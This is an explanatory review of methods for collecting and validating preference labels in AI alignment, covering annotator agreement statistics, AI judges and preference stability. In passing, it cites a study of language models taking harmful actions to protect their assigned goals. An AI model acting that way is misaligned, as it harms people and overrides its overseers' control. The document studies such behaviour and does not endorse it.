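Alignment researchers often use models as the judges in exhaustive studies because a model can answer thousands of questions cheaply. Mahajan and colleagues asked each model about all 120 pairs of their 16 values, in both orders and with five wordings, or 1,200 questions in all. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* compares prominent people, companies and countries, asking models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 about every pair in both orders. It drops refusals, so its results can be incomplete even though it asks about every pair. If models refuse mostly on sensitive pairs, the results will lack direct answers where they would have been most useful.

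*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) compared all 91 pairs of 14 goals to build a scale of importance, and all 231 pairs of 22 harms to build a scale of severity. The only judge was the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which answered ten versions of each question.

When Jaipersaud and Creager left some comparisons out of the calculation, the fitted scales predicted the direction of those comparisons 92.7% of the time for goals and 96.0% for harms. Comparing only some of the pairs would therefore probably have produced similar scales. Prediction was easier because the lists ranged from trivial to extreme. The goals, for example, included avoiding ten minutes offline and preventing a hundred deaths. A list of values that people consider about equally important would have more close pairs, which are harder to predict.

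Some lists are too long to compare every pair. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. These values form about 5.5 million pairs, and the researchers drew 150,000 of them at random, just under 3%. Models then wrote user requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. One scenario is about whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. Twelve models answered the requests, and Claude 4 Opus scored how strongly each answer favoured each value.

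The study aimed to find requests on which models disagreed, since these might reveal gaps or contradictions in developers' written guidelines. A random sample of pairs works well for that, and the study found more than 70,000 requests with substantial disagreement. But the sample can't give a reliable result for any particular pair, because it left out most pairs and had only a few requests for each of the others. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the list favours values that Claude expresses, and that most of the judges were Claude models.

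Human annotators can compare every pair when the list of categories is short. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked 590 people to compare answers to moral problems from seven sources: six language models and a group of people who weren't philosophers. The categories were the sources of the answers, not values. The study planned to compare all 21 pairs eight times on each of 12 problems, for a total of 2,016 comparisons.

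Kilov and colleagues calculated beforehand that eight repeats would give them an 85.6% chance of detecting a difference if the best source beat the worst about 60% of the time. The calculation assumed a statistical model fitted to all the votes together. Each pair had only 96 planned votes, so the margin of error for a single pair would be about 10 percentage points even if all the votes were independent. The study was therefore much better suited to ranking the seven sources than to determining which of two closely matched sources people preferred.

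Researchers can also compare only the pairs that are most likely to conflict in practice. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) compared language models' priorities with answers that members of the US public and AI practitioners had given in an earlier study. One task covered only selected values that might conflict while people are developing an AI system. This avoids collecting votes on unlikely conflicts, but researchers can't discover a conflict that they didn't think to include.

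### What full coverage cannot fix

A study can compare every pair of categories and still miss many situations. If all 20 examples comparing honesty with kindness are about poems, the result applies only to feedback on poems. Adding annotators would make that result more precise, but it wouldn't show what people want from medical advice. Researchers can reduce the problem by drawing examples from real requests, in roughly the proportions users send them, but the sample may then miss rare, serious cases.

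People can interpret vague category names differently, as annotators do with the word "helpful" in their instructions. One person may take "honesty" to mean not telling lies, while another thinks it includes volunteering unwelcome facts. Definitions help, but people can still apply the same definition differently.

The choice of categories also affects the overall ranking. Suppose privacy wins 60% of its comparisons with honesty and 40% of those with kindness, for an average of 50%. If the researchers split honesty into "truthfulness" and "openness", and privacy wins 60% against each, its average rises to 53% even though nobody's preferences have changed. Comparing every pair ensures that each category faces all the others, but it can't show whether the list gives some values too much weight.

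Priorities can also depend on the situation. People might prefer honesty in almost every example about medical advice and in almost none about an unwanted birthday present. With ten examples of each kind, honesty's overall win rate would be close to 50%, as it would be if people had no preference. Having several annotators judge each example helps distinguish these cases. If they usually agree on each example but the preferred value changes from one example to another, the preference probably depends on the situation.

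When people compare categories by name, their answers can't show that a preference depends on the situation unless "it depends" is an option. When Mahajan and colleagues let models answer "it depends" or "equal", those two answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of a model's answers about named values. If the models had been forced to pick one value, all of these answers would have looked like priorities.

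Leaving out the neutral answers made the stated rankings match the forced choices in the dilemmas more closely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, many did so very often, which left too few firm choices for a reliable ranking, and the correlations fell to around zero or below.

One person can also have conflicting priorities within a single case. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives the example of a choice between a group of 1,000 people and a group that includes the person's mother. The person has reason to choose the first group for its size and the second out of family loyalty. A forced choice records which group they pick but not the conflict between their priorities.

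The paper also shows that case-by-case comparisons can miss beliefs about how a rule should work as a whole. For example, someone might want two neighbourhoods to take turns receiving a scarce service. Asking which neighbourhood should receive it on one occasion gives that person no way to say so, however many pairs the study covers.

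## How far do annotators agree, and what does agreement show?

A label records one person's choice between two answers, and another person might have chosen differently. To find out how often this happens, researchers show some pairs to more than one annotator and measure how often their labels match, which is called inter-annotator agreement. They use the result as evidence that a dataset is reliable and to decide whether an AI judge can replace human annotators.

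### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same label. It can make careless annotators look reliable, because two people who choose by tossing coins will match about half the time.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the raw agreement. P_e is the agreement we would expect if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

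If two annotators match on 70% of pairs and each chooses answer A half the time, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40. If they still match on 70% of pairs but each chooses A 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.06.

Such a lopsided split can come from how researchers label the answers. If A always means the newer of two models, and people usually prefer the newer one, a kappa of 0.06 means that annotators agree only slightly more often than their general preference for that model would predict. If researchers instead choose at random which answer in each pair to call A, the choices split about evenly between A and B, and the same judgements give a kappa of about 0.40.

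Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement as 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the disagreement observed between annotators and D_e is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the labels in the dataset. With 70% agreement and evenly split choices, alpha is about 0.40. It suits large projects because it works with any number of annotators, even if each labels only some of the pairs.

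Alpha and a weighted version of kappa can also count some disagreements more heavily than others. The usual "quadratic" weighting squares the distance between two labels. On a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", a disagreement between the two ends therefore counts 16 times as much as one between neighboring points.

Researchers often describe kappa values in words. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) uses a 1977 scale on which values up to 0.20 are slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. These boundaries are conventions, and a "substantial" kappa may not be high enough for a particular use.

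### What studies have found

The InstructGPT team reported in 2022 that its main annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group that hadn't been screened for agreement with the researchers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, so the screening did not obviously make annotators agree more with each other.

Anthropic's study from the same year found only about 63% agreement, on some 320 comparisons, between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers rather than among crowdworkers. Anthropic hadn't selected the workers for agreement. If annotators choose each option equally often, 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 and 63% to about 0.26.

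*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) collected votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to the 80 MT-bench questions. On the first question of each conversation, two people agreed 63% of the time when a tie counted as a third verdict, and 81% of the time when only votes for a winner counted. Dropping ties raises chance agreement from 33% to 50%, which explains only part of the increase.

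Larger datasets of ordinary chatbot requests show less agreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual labels in two of them. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and the weighted kappa was 0.268. In HelpSteer2, three to five people used a scale of 1 to 5 to score both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs. The researchers treated the difference between a person's two scores as a preference, and the weighted kappa was 0.389.

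HelpSteer2's higher figure doesn't show that scoring produces more agreement than comparing, because the two datasets used different prompts and annotators. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator clearly preferred one answer while at least one other clearly preferred the opposite answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreements to personal taste and unclear requests, not mistakes.

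The standard public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, so agreement measured on it is higher than it would be with those pairs included. Zhang and colleagues put them back for their analysis.

In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) found that agreement was close to chance. They showed 115 volunteers two pairs of words or images and asked which pair was more alike, without allowing a tie. On the 161 questions that exactly two people answered, the two agreed 52.8% of the time, giving a kappa of 0.056. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the result is compatible with guessing.

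The kappa is low because people hardly agreed. Li and colleagues attribute it partly to balanced choices, which they say increase the agreement expected by chance, but with two options, chance agreement is lowest, at 50%, when choices are balanced. They also report that a majority formed on 75.7% of the questions with several answers, but an odd number of votes between two options always produces a majority, even if everyone guesses.

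Annotators agree much more when they have something definite to check. The annotators in *Judge's Verdict* scored answers as wrong, partly right or right by comparing them with a reference answer, and their average kappa was 0.801. By contrast, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distill, Debate, Discover*, asked two language technology researchers to rank AI-written research proposals on qualities such as novelty and clarity. The two researchers gave the same verdict on only 44% of the resulting comparisons.

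| Study or dataset | Task | Annotators | Treatment of ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Rank answers to customers' requests | About 40 contractors, plus a separate group | Allowed | 72.6% and 77.3% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Choose the more helpful or more harmful reply | Researchers against crowdworkers | Weakest preferences removed | About 63% |
| MT-bench, 2023 | Compare answers to 80 questions | 58, mostly graduate students | Counted, then dropped | 63%, then 81% |
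| MultiPref | Compare answers to chatbot requests | Four per pair | Allowed | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Score both answers from 1 to 5 | Three to five per pair | Equal scores | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| Han and colleagues | Score answers against a reference | Three experts per answer | Not a comparison | Kappa 0.801, alpha 0.79 |
| Ma and colleagues | Rank research proposals | Two researchers | Counted | 44% exact |
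| Li and colleagues | Choose the more similar pair of items | 115 volunteers | Not allowed | 52.8%, kappa 0.056 |

Agreement depends partly on how different the answers are, so these figures don't show which project had the most careful annotators. On MT-bench, GPT-4's agreement with people was about 70% when two models were closely matched and nearly 100% when one was much better than the other.

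### How ties change the result

The two researchers in *Distill, Debate, Discover* agreed on only 44% of comparisons, but they chose opposite winners in just 10%. In the other 46%, one called a tie and the other chose a winner.

Much of the difference came from one annotator, who called a tie in 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the quality being judged. The other did so in at most 17%. On clarity, the two gave the same verdict only 20% of the time but never chose opposite winners.

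Dropping the ties would give another figure. The two researchers contradicted each other in 10% of comparisons and matched in 44%, so both chose a winner in at most 54%. Agreement without ties was therefore at most 44/54, or 81%, and it was lower if some of the matches were ties on both sides. Depending on how ties are treated, the same judgements could be reported as 44%, up to 81%, or 90% agreement.

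The 90% figure is the easiest to misread, because an annotator who called every comparison a tie would never contradict anyone and would score 100% without reading the proposals. Exact agreement is too strict, because it penalizes a slight difference in willingness to call a tie as much as a complete reversal. Reporting every combination of judgments, including how often each annotator calls a tie, avoids both problems.

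This result is also imprecise. The 150 comparisons came from only ten research topics, and Ma and colleagues give a 95% interval of 30% to 58% for exact agreement.

### How accurate can the labels be?

Agreement between annotators also limits how well any reward model or AI judge can predict their labels. The usual calculation assumes that every pair has a correct answer, and that each annotator finds it with the same probability, a, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

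P_o = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2P_o − 1)) / 2

If annotators agree 73% of the time, roughly the rate in the InstructGPT study, each is right about 84% of the time. A judge that always picked the better answer would therefore match a single annotator's labels only about 84% of the time.

Majority votes raise this ceiling. A majority of three is right when all three annotators are right or exactly two of them are:

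a³ + 3a²(1 − a)

For a = 0.84, this is about 93%.

InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators whose labels they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other annotators. They predicted an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator would have, and scored below the 84% ceiling for single labels. If a reward model scored well above that ceiling, either it would be predicting the annotators' mistakes as well as their correct choices, or the assumptions used to calculate the ceiling would be wrong.

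The equation has a second solution, 16%, because annotators who were independently wrong 84% of the time would agree just as often as annotators who were right 84% of the time. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from the agreement rate alone, so they choose the higher solution by assuming that people do better than chance.

The calculation also fails if pairs differ in difficulty. If all annotators got the same 46% of pairs right and guessed on the other 54%, two annotators would still agree 73% of the time, because half of their guesses would match. But each would be right 73% of the time, not 84%. A majority vote of three would be no more accurate, since the majority of three guesses is no more likely to be right than a single guess.

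Shared biases do more damage. Suppose that in 30% of pairs the worse answer sounds better, and 80% of people choose it. In the remaining pairs, people choose correctly 85% of the time. Annotators again agree on about 73% of pairs:

0.3 × (0.8² + 0.2²) + 0.7 × (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.73

But each annotator is right only about 66% of the time, and a majority of three is right about 69% of the time, far below the 93% the formula predicts. Adding more annotators would raise the majority's accuracy only to about 70%, because most people would still choose the better-sounding answer in the misleading pairs.

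Checking labels against a different source can expose this kind of error if that source doesn't share it. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which human annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time and a group of AI annotators about 64% of the time. These would be the annotators' accuracy rates if the experts were always right. Experts make mistakes too, so the true rates could be higher, or lower if the experts and annotators made the same mistakes.

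### What "human-level agreement" means for an AI judge

Researchers often say that an AI judge has reached human-level agreement if it agrees with people at least as often as people agree with one another. MT-bench made this comparison popular. With ties dropped, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

GPT-4's lead is uncertain, partly because the two rates came from different sets of votes, 859 for GPT-4 and 479 for people. The human rate has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. GPT-4 also judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted inconsistent verdicts as ties, so excluding ties removed cases where its verdict changed with the order. With ties included, GPT-4's rate was 66% against 63% for people on the first question of each conversation, and 66% against 67% on the follow-up question.

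When people disagreed with GPT-4 and then saw its verdict, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. The verdicts may have shown them something they had missed, or they may have deferred to a confident explanation, as the annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions in the study of community conversations seem to have done.

Even if a judge reliably agreed with annotators more often than they agreed with each other, that wouldn't show that it was more accurate than people. In the example with misleading pairs, a judge that always picked the more popular answer would agree with individual annotators about 84% of the time, compared with 73% between annotators, but would choose the worse answer in 30% of pairs. A judge that was always right would agree with annotators only about 66% of the time, so a researcher who required human-level agreement would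 reject it and accept the one that always picked the popular answer.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a more exact way to decide whether an AI judge can replace human annotators. At least three people label a sample, usually of 50 to 100 items, and the AI judge labels the same items. The test then works as follows:

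1. Set one person aside. For each item, check whether the AI judge or that person better matches the labels of the remaining people.
2. Calculate ρ_AI, the share of items on which the AI does at least as well as the person, and ρ_H, the share on which the person does at least as well as the AI. Equal results count for both.
3. Test whether ρ_AI is greater than ρ_H − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using AI, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
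4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several statistical tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of the people.

An AI judge can pass this test without being as good as the people it replaces. If an expert does at least as well as the AI on 85% of items, and the AI does at least as well as the expert on 75%, the expert is ahead by 10 percentage points. But if the test allows a gap of 20 points and there are enough items, the AI still wins. This allowance may be sensible when expert time is scarce, but it means that a winning judge has only been shown to be good enough for its price.

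Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting, but none passed on the tenth, MT-bench. In the main test on that dataset, GPT-4o did at least as well as a randomly chosen expert on 77% of items, yet it did not beat any of the three experts by the test's standard. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might do better.

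This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier MT-bench result. Calderon and colleagues had only 120 items, with about two experts judging each one, so setting one expert aside usually left only one other to compare with. They point out that disagreement among annotators also makes the test harder to pass. A failure can therefore mean that the judge is poor, that the sample is too small, or that the annotators don't agree enough to provide a clear standard.

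The test still treats people as the standard. For tasks where annotators choose between fixed labels, Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge by their measure always gives the annotators' majority verdict. If most annotators prefer an answer that contains a false claim, the best judge picks that answer too.

### Recent checks of AI judges

*Judge's Verdict* tested 54 AI judges on 1,994 answers that experts had also scored. A judge first had to reach a correlation of 0.80 with the experts' average scores, and 36 did. The researchers then compared each judge's kappa with the experts to the experts' kappas with one another. They put 27 judges in the top tier, including GPT-4.5 and several much smaller open models.

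The second step is useful because a judge's scores can correlate highly with people's scores and still be wrong. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores every answer about 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores have a correlation of 0.95 with people's, but a kappa of only 0.45. This error would cancel out in a pairwise comparison.

The number of judges that count as human-level depends on the cutoff. Han and colleagues required a judge's kappa to be no more than one standard deviation below the experts' average. A limit of half a standard deviation would have put 18 judges in the top tier, and 1.96 standard deviations would have put 33 there. The standard deviation comes from only three kappas, one for each pair of experts. If one expert had been less consistent, the spread would probably have been wider and more judges might have passed.

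Many studies check their judge on a much smaller scale. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to compare the helpfulness of answers in six languages. To check it in three of them, one native speaker per language judged about 100 pairs. Kappa was 0.657 for English, 0.627 for Korean and 0.646 for Chinese, and agreement was 88% to 93% on pairs where neither the model nor the speaker called a tie.

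The judge and the annotators chose opposite winners in 7% to 12% of the pairs without ties, so Yoon and colleagues go too far in concluding that the two disagreed only about what counted as a tie. The study had one annotator per language, so it also can't show whether another native speaker would have agreed with the first more often than GPT-5-mini did.

Agreement between two AI judges is weaker evidence than agreement between an AI judge and a person, because models may share errors. On the research proposals, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict 82% of the time, but each matched the human researchers only about 64% to 65% of the time. Some of that gap comes from the human annotator who called many ties.

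Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, found a similar pattern with images. They used two AI models to check whether 900 generated images matched their descriptions. The models' scores correlated at 0.881 with each other, while their average correlated at 0.718 with a trained person's scores. The models and the person disagreed on whether to keep or reject an image 14% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.778.

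Good overall agreement can also hide a systematic weakness. Roy and colleagues built pairs in which a familiar-looking image got one detail wrong and a less familiar one was correct. One prompt described a pond scene with an animal and a single small branch behind it. The correct image showed a cockroach, while the other showed a cat but got the branch wrong. Many automatic scoring systems often scored the familiar image higher, while people more often chose the one that matched the prompt. If a test contains few pairs of this kind, a scoring system can fail on all of them and still agree with people most of the time.

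### Agreement and validity

High agreement is evidence of reliability but not of validity. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small AI judges score each of 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated at only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average scores from nine people. Llama's scores were also about 23 points higher on average than the human scores.

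Tiwari could see the problem by comparing against the human scores. When the human scores are the ground truth, agreement among the nine people cannot reveal an error they all share. Finding such an error takes outside evidence, such as a known answer or the result of following the advice.

Low agreement doesn't prove that a measurement is invalid. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other, two people chosen at random will agree only 52% of the time. If every pair in a study split this way and the positions of the answers were randomised, kappa would be about 0.04. A researcher with 1,000 independent votes on a pair could still estimate the 60% share to within about 3 percentage points. The votes would therefore be a good measure of how popular each answer is, even though they wouldn't reliably predict which one a particular person prefers.

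An agreement rate of 52% could equally come from people who weren't paying attention or from people with firm but differing preferences. A repeat test would help to tell these apart, because people with firm preferences would make the same choices again. The volunteers in *Aligned Machine* each completed a single session with no repeated questions, so the study can't show how much of their disagreement came from carelessness and how much from real differences in what they thought was similar.

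## Do annotators report stable preferences, and whose preferences are they?

When two annotators disagree, they may want different things, or they may have no settled preference and might choose differently tomorrow. Survey researchers have studied the second possibility since the 1960s. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same question, asked months apart, were only weakly related on several political issues. Many of those answers were apparently non-attitudes, given by people who had no real opinion.

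The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. One sign of this is that people sometimes choose A over B but then score B higher. Another is that they react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality", which mean the same thing. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference still contains some information about what a person cares about.

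Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers is often easier than answering an abstract political question, but they expect the most trouble when annotators judge harmfulness, political neutrality or emotional support.

### What repeated ratings show

In the most widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely judges an answer twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets that allow some checking of consistency. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, PRISM, in which participants scored chatbot answers with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. In the second, PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

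When the same person had rated two similar prompts, the researchers called the scores inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

Many of these differences may be reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs matched word for word in both prompt and answer. In PluriHarms, four of the seven prompt pairs differed in ways that the researchers thought should affect the score. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and the other asked what personal details it holds about its pupils.

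For the three PluriHarms pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of annotators' scores differed by more than 15 points between the two requests in a pair, and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average score also fell, from 80 to 65, so annotators as a group saw the second request as less harmful. Some may have read "maximise power output" as ordinary engineering.

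The strictest test covers 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave different scores to the same answer from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by hand:

- They classed 25 as non-attitudes. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.
- They classed 14 as constructed preferences. One person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or as evasive.
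- In four cases the person seemed confused or inattentive. One gave 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt.
- They put the last case down to a real but unsettled opinion.

These figures don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers included only cases where a person's two scores for the same answer differed by at least 15 points. The researchers also sorted cases partly by their own view of whether anyone could have a preference about the content, which largely explains why all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar content were classed as non-attitudes.

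It is also uncertain whether these people changed their minds over time. The PRISM task took about 70 minutes on average. After the first turn of a conversation, participants rated two replies from the same model at once, and the replies to a simple message could be identical. Some of the 44 prompts are follow-ups, such as thanks for helpful advice, which a person is unlikely to have typed twice. Some participants may therefore have been scoring two copies of the same answer. A 50-point difference between identical copies would still be meaningless, but it wouldn't show that a preference had changed from one day to the next.

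### Does filtering reveal a bias?

The most striking figure in the paper is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This analysis uses a different definition of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

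inconsistency = V_theme / V_random

V_theme is the variance of the person's scores within the theme, and V_random is the average variance in groups of the same size drawn at random from all that person's scores. A ratio near 1 means the person's scores vary about as much within the theme as they do in general.

This ratio compares scores for different prompts, not repeated scores for the same one, so annotators who make careful distinctions can appear inconsistent. Suppose two annotators both score harmless prompts near 0 and would repeat all their scores exactly if asked again. The first gives five prompts about weapons 100 each. The second gives them 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, because some seem more dangerous than others. The second annotator gets the higher inconsistency ratio, although both are equally stable.

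The upper limit of the scale could also explain some of the apparent bias. Annotators with below-median inconsistency gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements lean towards permissiveness. But strict annotators may look consistent simply because their scores for harmful prompts bunch up near 100, where they have little room to vary.

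The researchers also simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with drawing panels from everyone, using only the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half changed 11. It isn't clear how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Because removing either half changed some verdicts, the simulation is good evidence that a small panel's verdicts depend on who sits on it, but weak evidence that the excluded people had no real opinion. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

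Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. Demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so developers can't avoid the problem by recruiting a different kind of person. The paper also argues that errors leaning in one direction don't average out in large datasets. That is correct in principle, but the main evidence for such a lean is the link with permissiveness, which the limit of the scale may partly explain. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in the data developers use, or how much they affect finished models.

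### Repeating the same comparison

An annotator's scores can change without changing which answer they prefer. Someone who scores two answers 87 and 70 on Monday, then 54 and 40 on Thursday, prefers the same answer both times. To test whether comparisons are stable, researchers have to ask annotators to repeat the comparisons, not just the scoring.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten participants return after three days and judge 75 pairs of answers again without seeing their earlier choices.

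| First choice | Same answer preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The margin of error for the overall figure is about 11 percentage points if the 75 repeats are independent, but it is probably wider because they all came from ten people. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a margin of error of about 22 points, so it could be due to chance.

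The 68% also understates stability in one respect, because switching from a preference to a tie counted as not preferring the same answer. Participants called a tie in 18% of comparisons in the main study. If they did so equally often on the repeat, they switched to the other answer only about 14% of the time.

The test was easy in other respects. Participants judged answers to their own questions, the researchers had picked pairs with large differences, and some participants may have remembered their choices from three days earlier. Paid annotators comparing similar answers to strangers' questions may well have less stable preferences.

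Ignoring ties, we would expect 68% from someone who has an 80% chance of picking their usual favourite each time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Such choices are noisy but far from random, and a developer can learn from them, especially with several votes per pair. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences. If an annotator prefers A in 75% of contexts, training a model on that weak preference can be reasonable. The danger comes when the choice depends on something the model shouldn't learn, such as which answer came first.

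People can also contradict themselves within minutes. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to talk to four anonymous models at once. Participants then ranked the four and scored each from 0 to 100. They gave their top-ranked model their highest score only 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Across all pairs of models, excluding ties, the rankings and scores gave the same order about 79% of the time.

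General preferences seem to last much longer. In 2023 the participants had written a few sentences about how AI should behave, and 92% of those who returned agreed that the description still reflected their preferences. Just under half edited it, usually only slightly. Asking people to write a new description would have been a harder test, because agreeing with one's own words is easy. A lasting preference for accurate and polite answers also does not determine which of two such answers a person will prefer.

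### Why people disagree with one another

Even annotators with perfectly stable preferences may disagree with each other about which answer is better. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and sorted them by likely cause, allowing more than one cause for each.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
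| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical difficulty of the explanation | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| One answer refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. A reader who wants advice on style and skin tone may choose the longer answer, and one who wants a quick reply may choose the shorter one. If most annotators chose the longer answer, that would show only that more of them wanted detail.

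The researchers inferred these causes without asking the annotators to explain their choices. When three of the researchers separately labelled the same disagreements, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6. Still, only 14% to 24% of the disagreements involved errors, so better fact-checking wouldn't resolve most of them.

Reward models tend to hide these differences. Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined HelpSteer2 scores, which run from 1 to 5. When annotators agreed on the better answer, the model's scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points. When annotators clearly preferred opposite answers, the scores still differed by an average of 1.34 points. A chatbot trained on these rewards would learn to take one side of a divided question almost as firmly as it learns to avoid answers nobody likes.

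### How the choice of people changes the result

Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM to show how much the results of human feedback depend on who gives it. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. They asked participants to discuss values and controversial subjects as well as anything they liked.

Different groups ranked the models differently. Among US participants, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower than it did overall. Llama 7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this is probably chance, because the rankings varied a lot between random samples of 100 people. Groups also discussed different topics, but people with different backgrounds gave different ratings even when they asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists.

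Kirk and colleagues then simulated small groups choosing one model for everybody. Each group picked the model its members rated highest, and the researchers checked how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups more often picked a model that suited the population poorly. In the US sample, groups of 100 men tended to choose worse for the whole population than mixed groups of 100. Groups of 100 white participants chose slightly better for the population on average, but worse for non-white participants.

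No model satisfied everyone. When Americans saw the most popular model alongside three others, they rated it highest about 45% of the time, which is well above the 25% expected by chance but still less than half.

PRISM's participants were much more varied than InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors, but they weren't representative of the world's population. All spoke English and found the study through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Only the UK and US samples, of about 300 people each, were matched to census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. The results for Asia and Africa come from a few participants in each country.

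Comparisons can also create disagreement by forcing people to choose between answers they would accept. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers as acceptable or not. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of prompts, at least two of the answers were acceptable to a majority. The paper gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which one person may date to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. In a pairwise comparison, annotators would have to choose one date over the other even if they accepted both.

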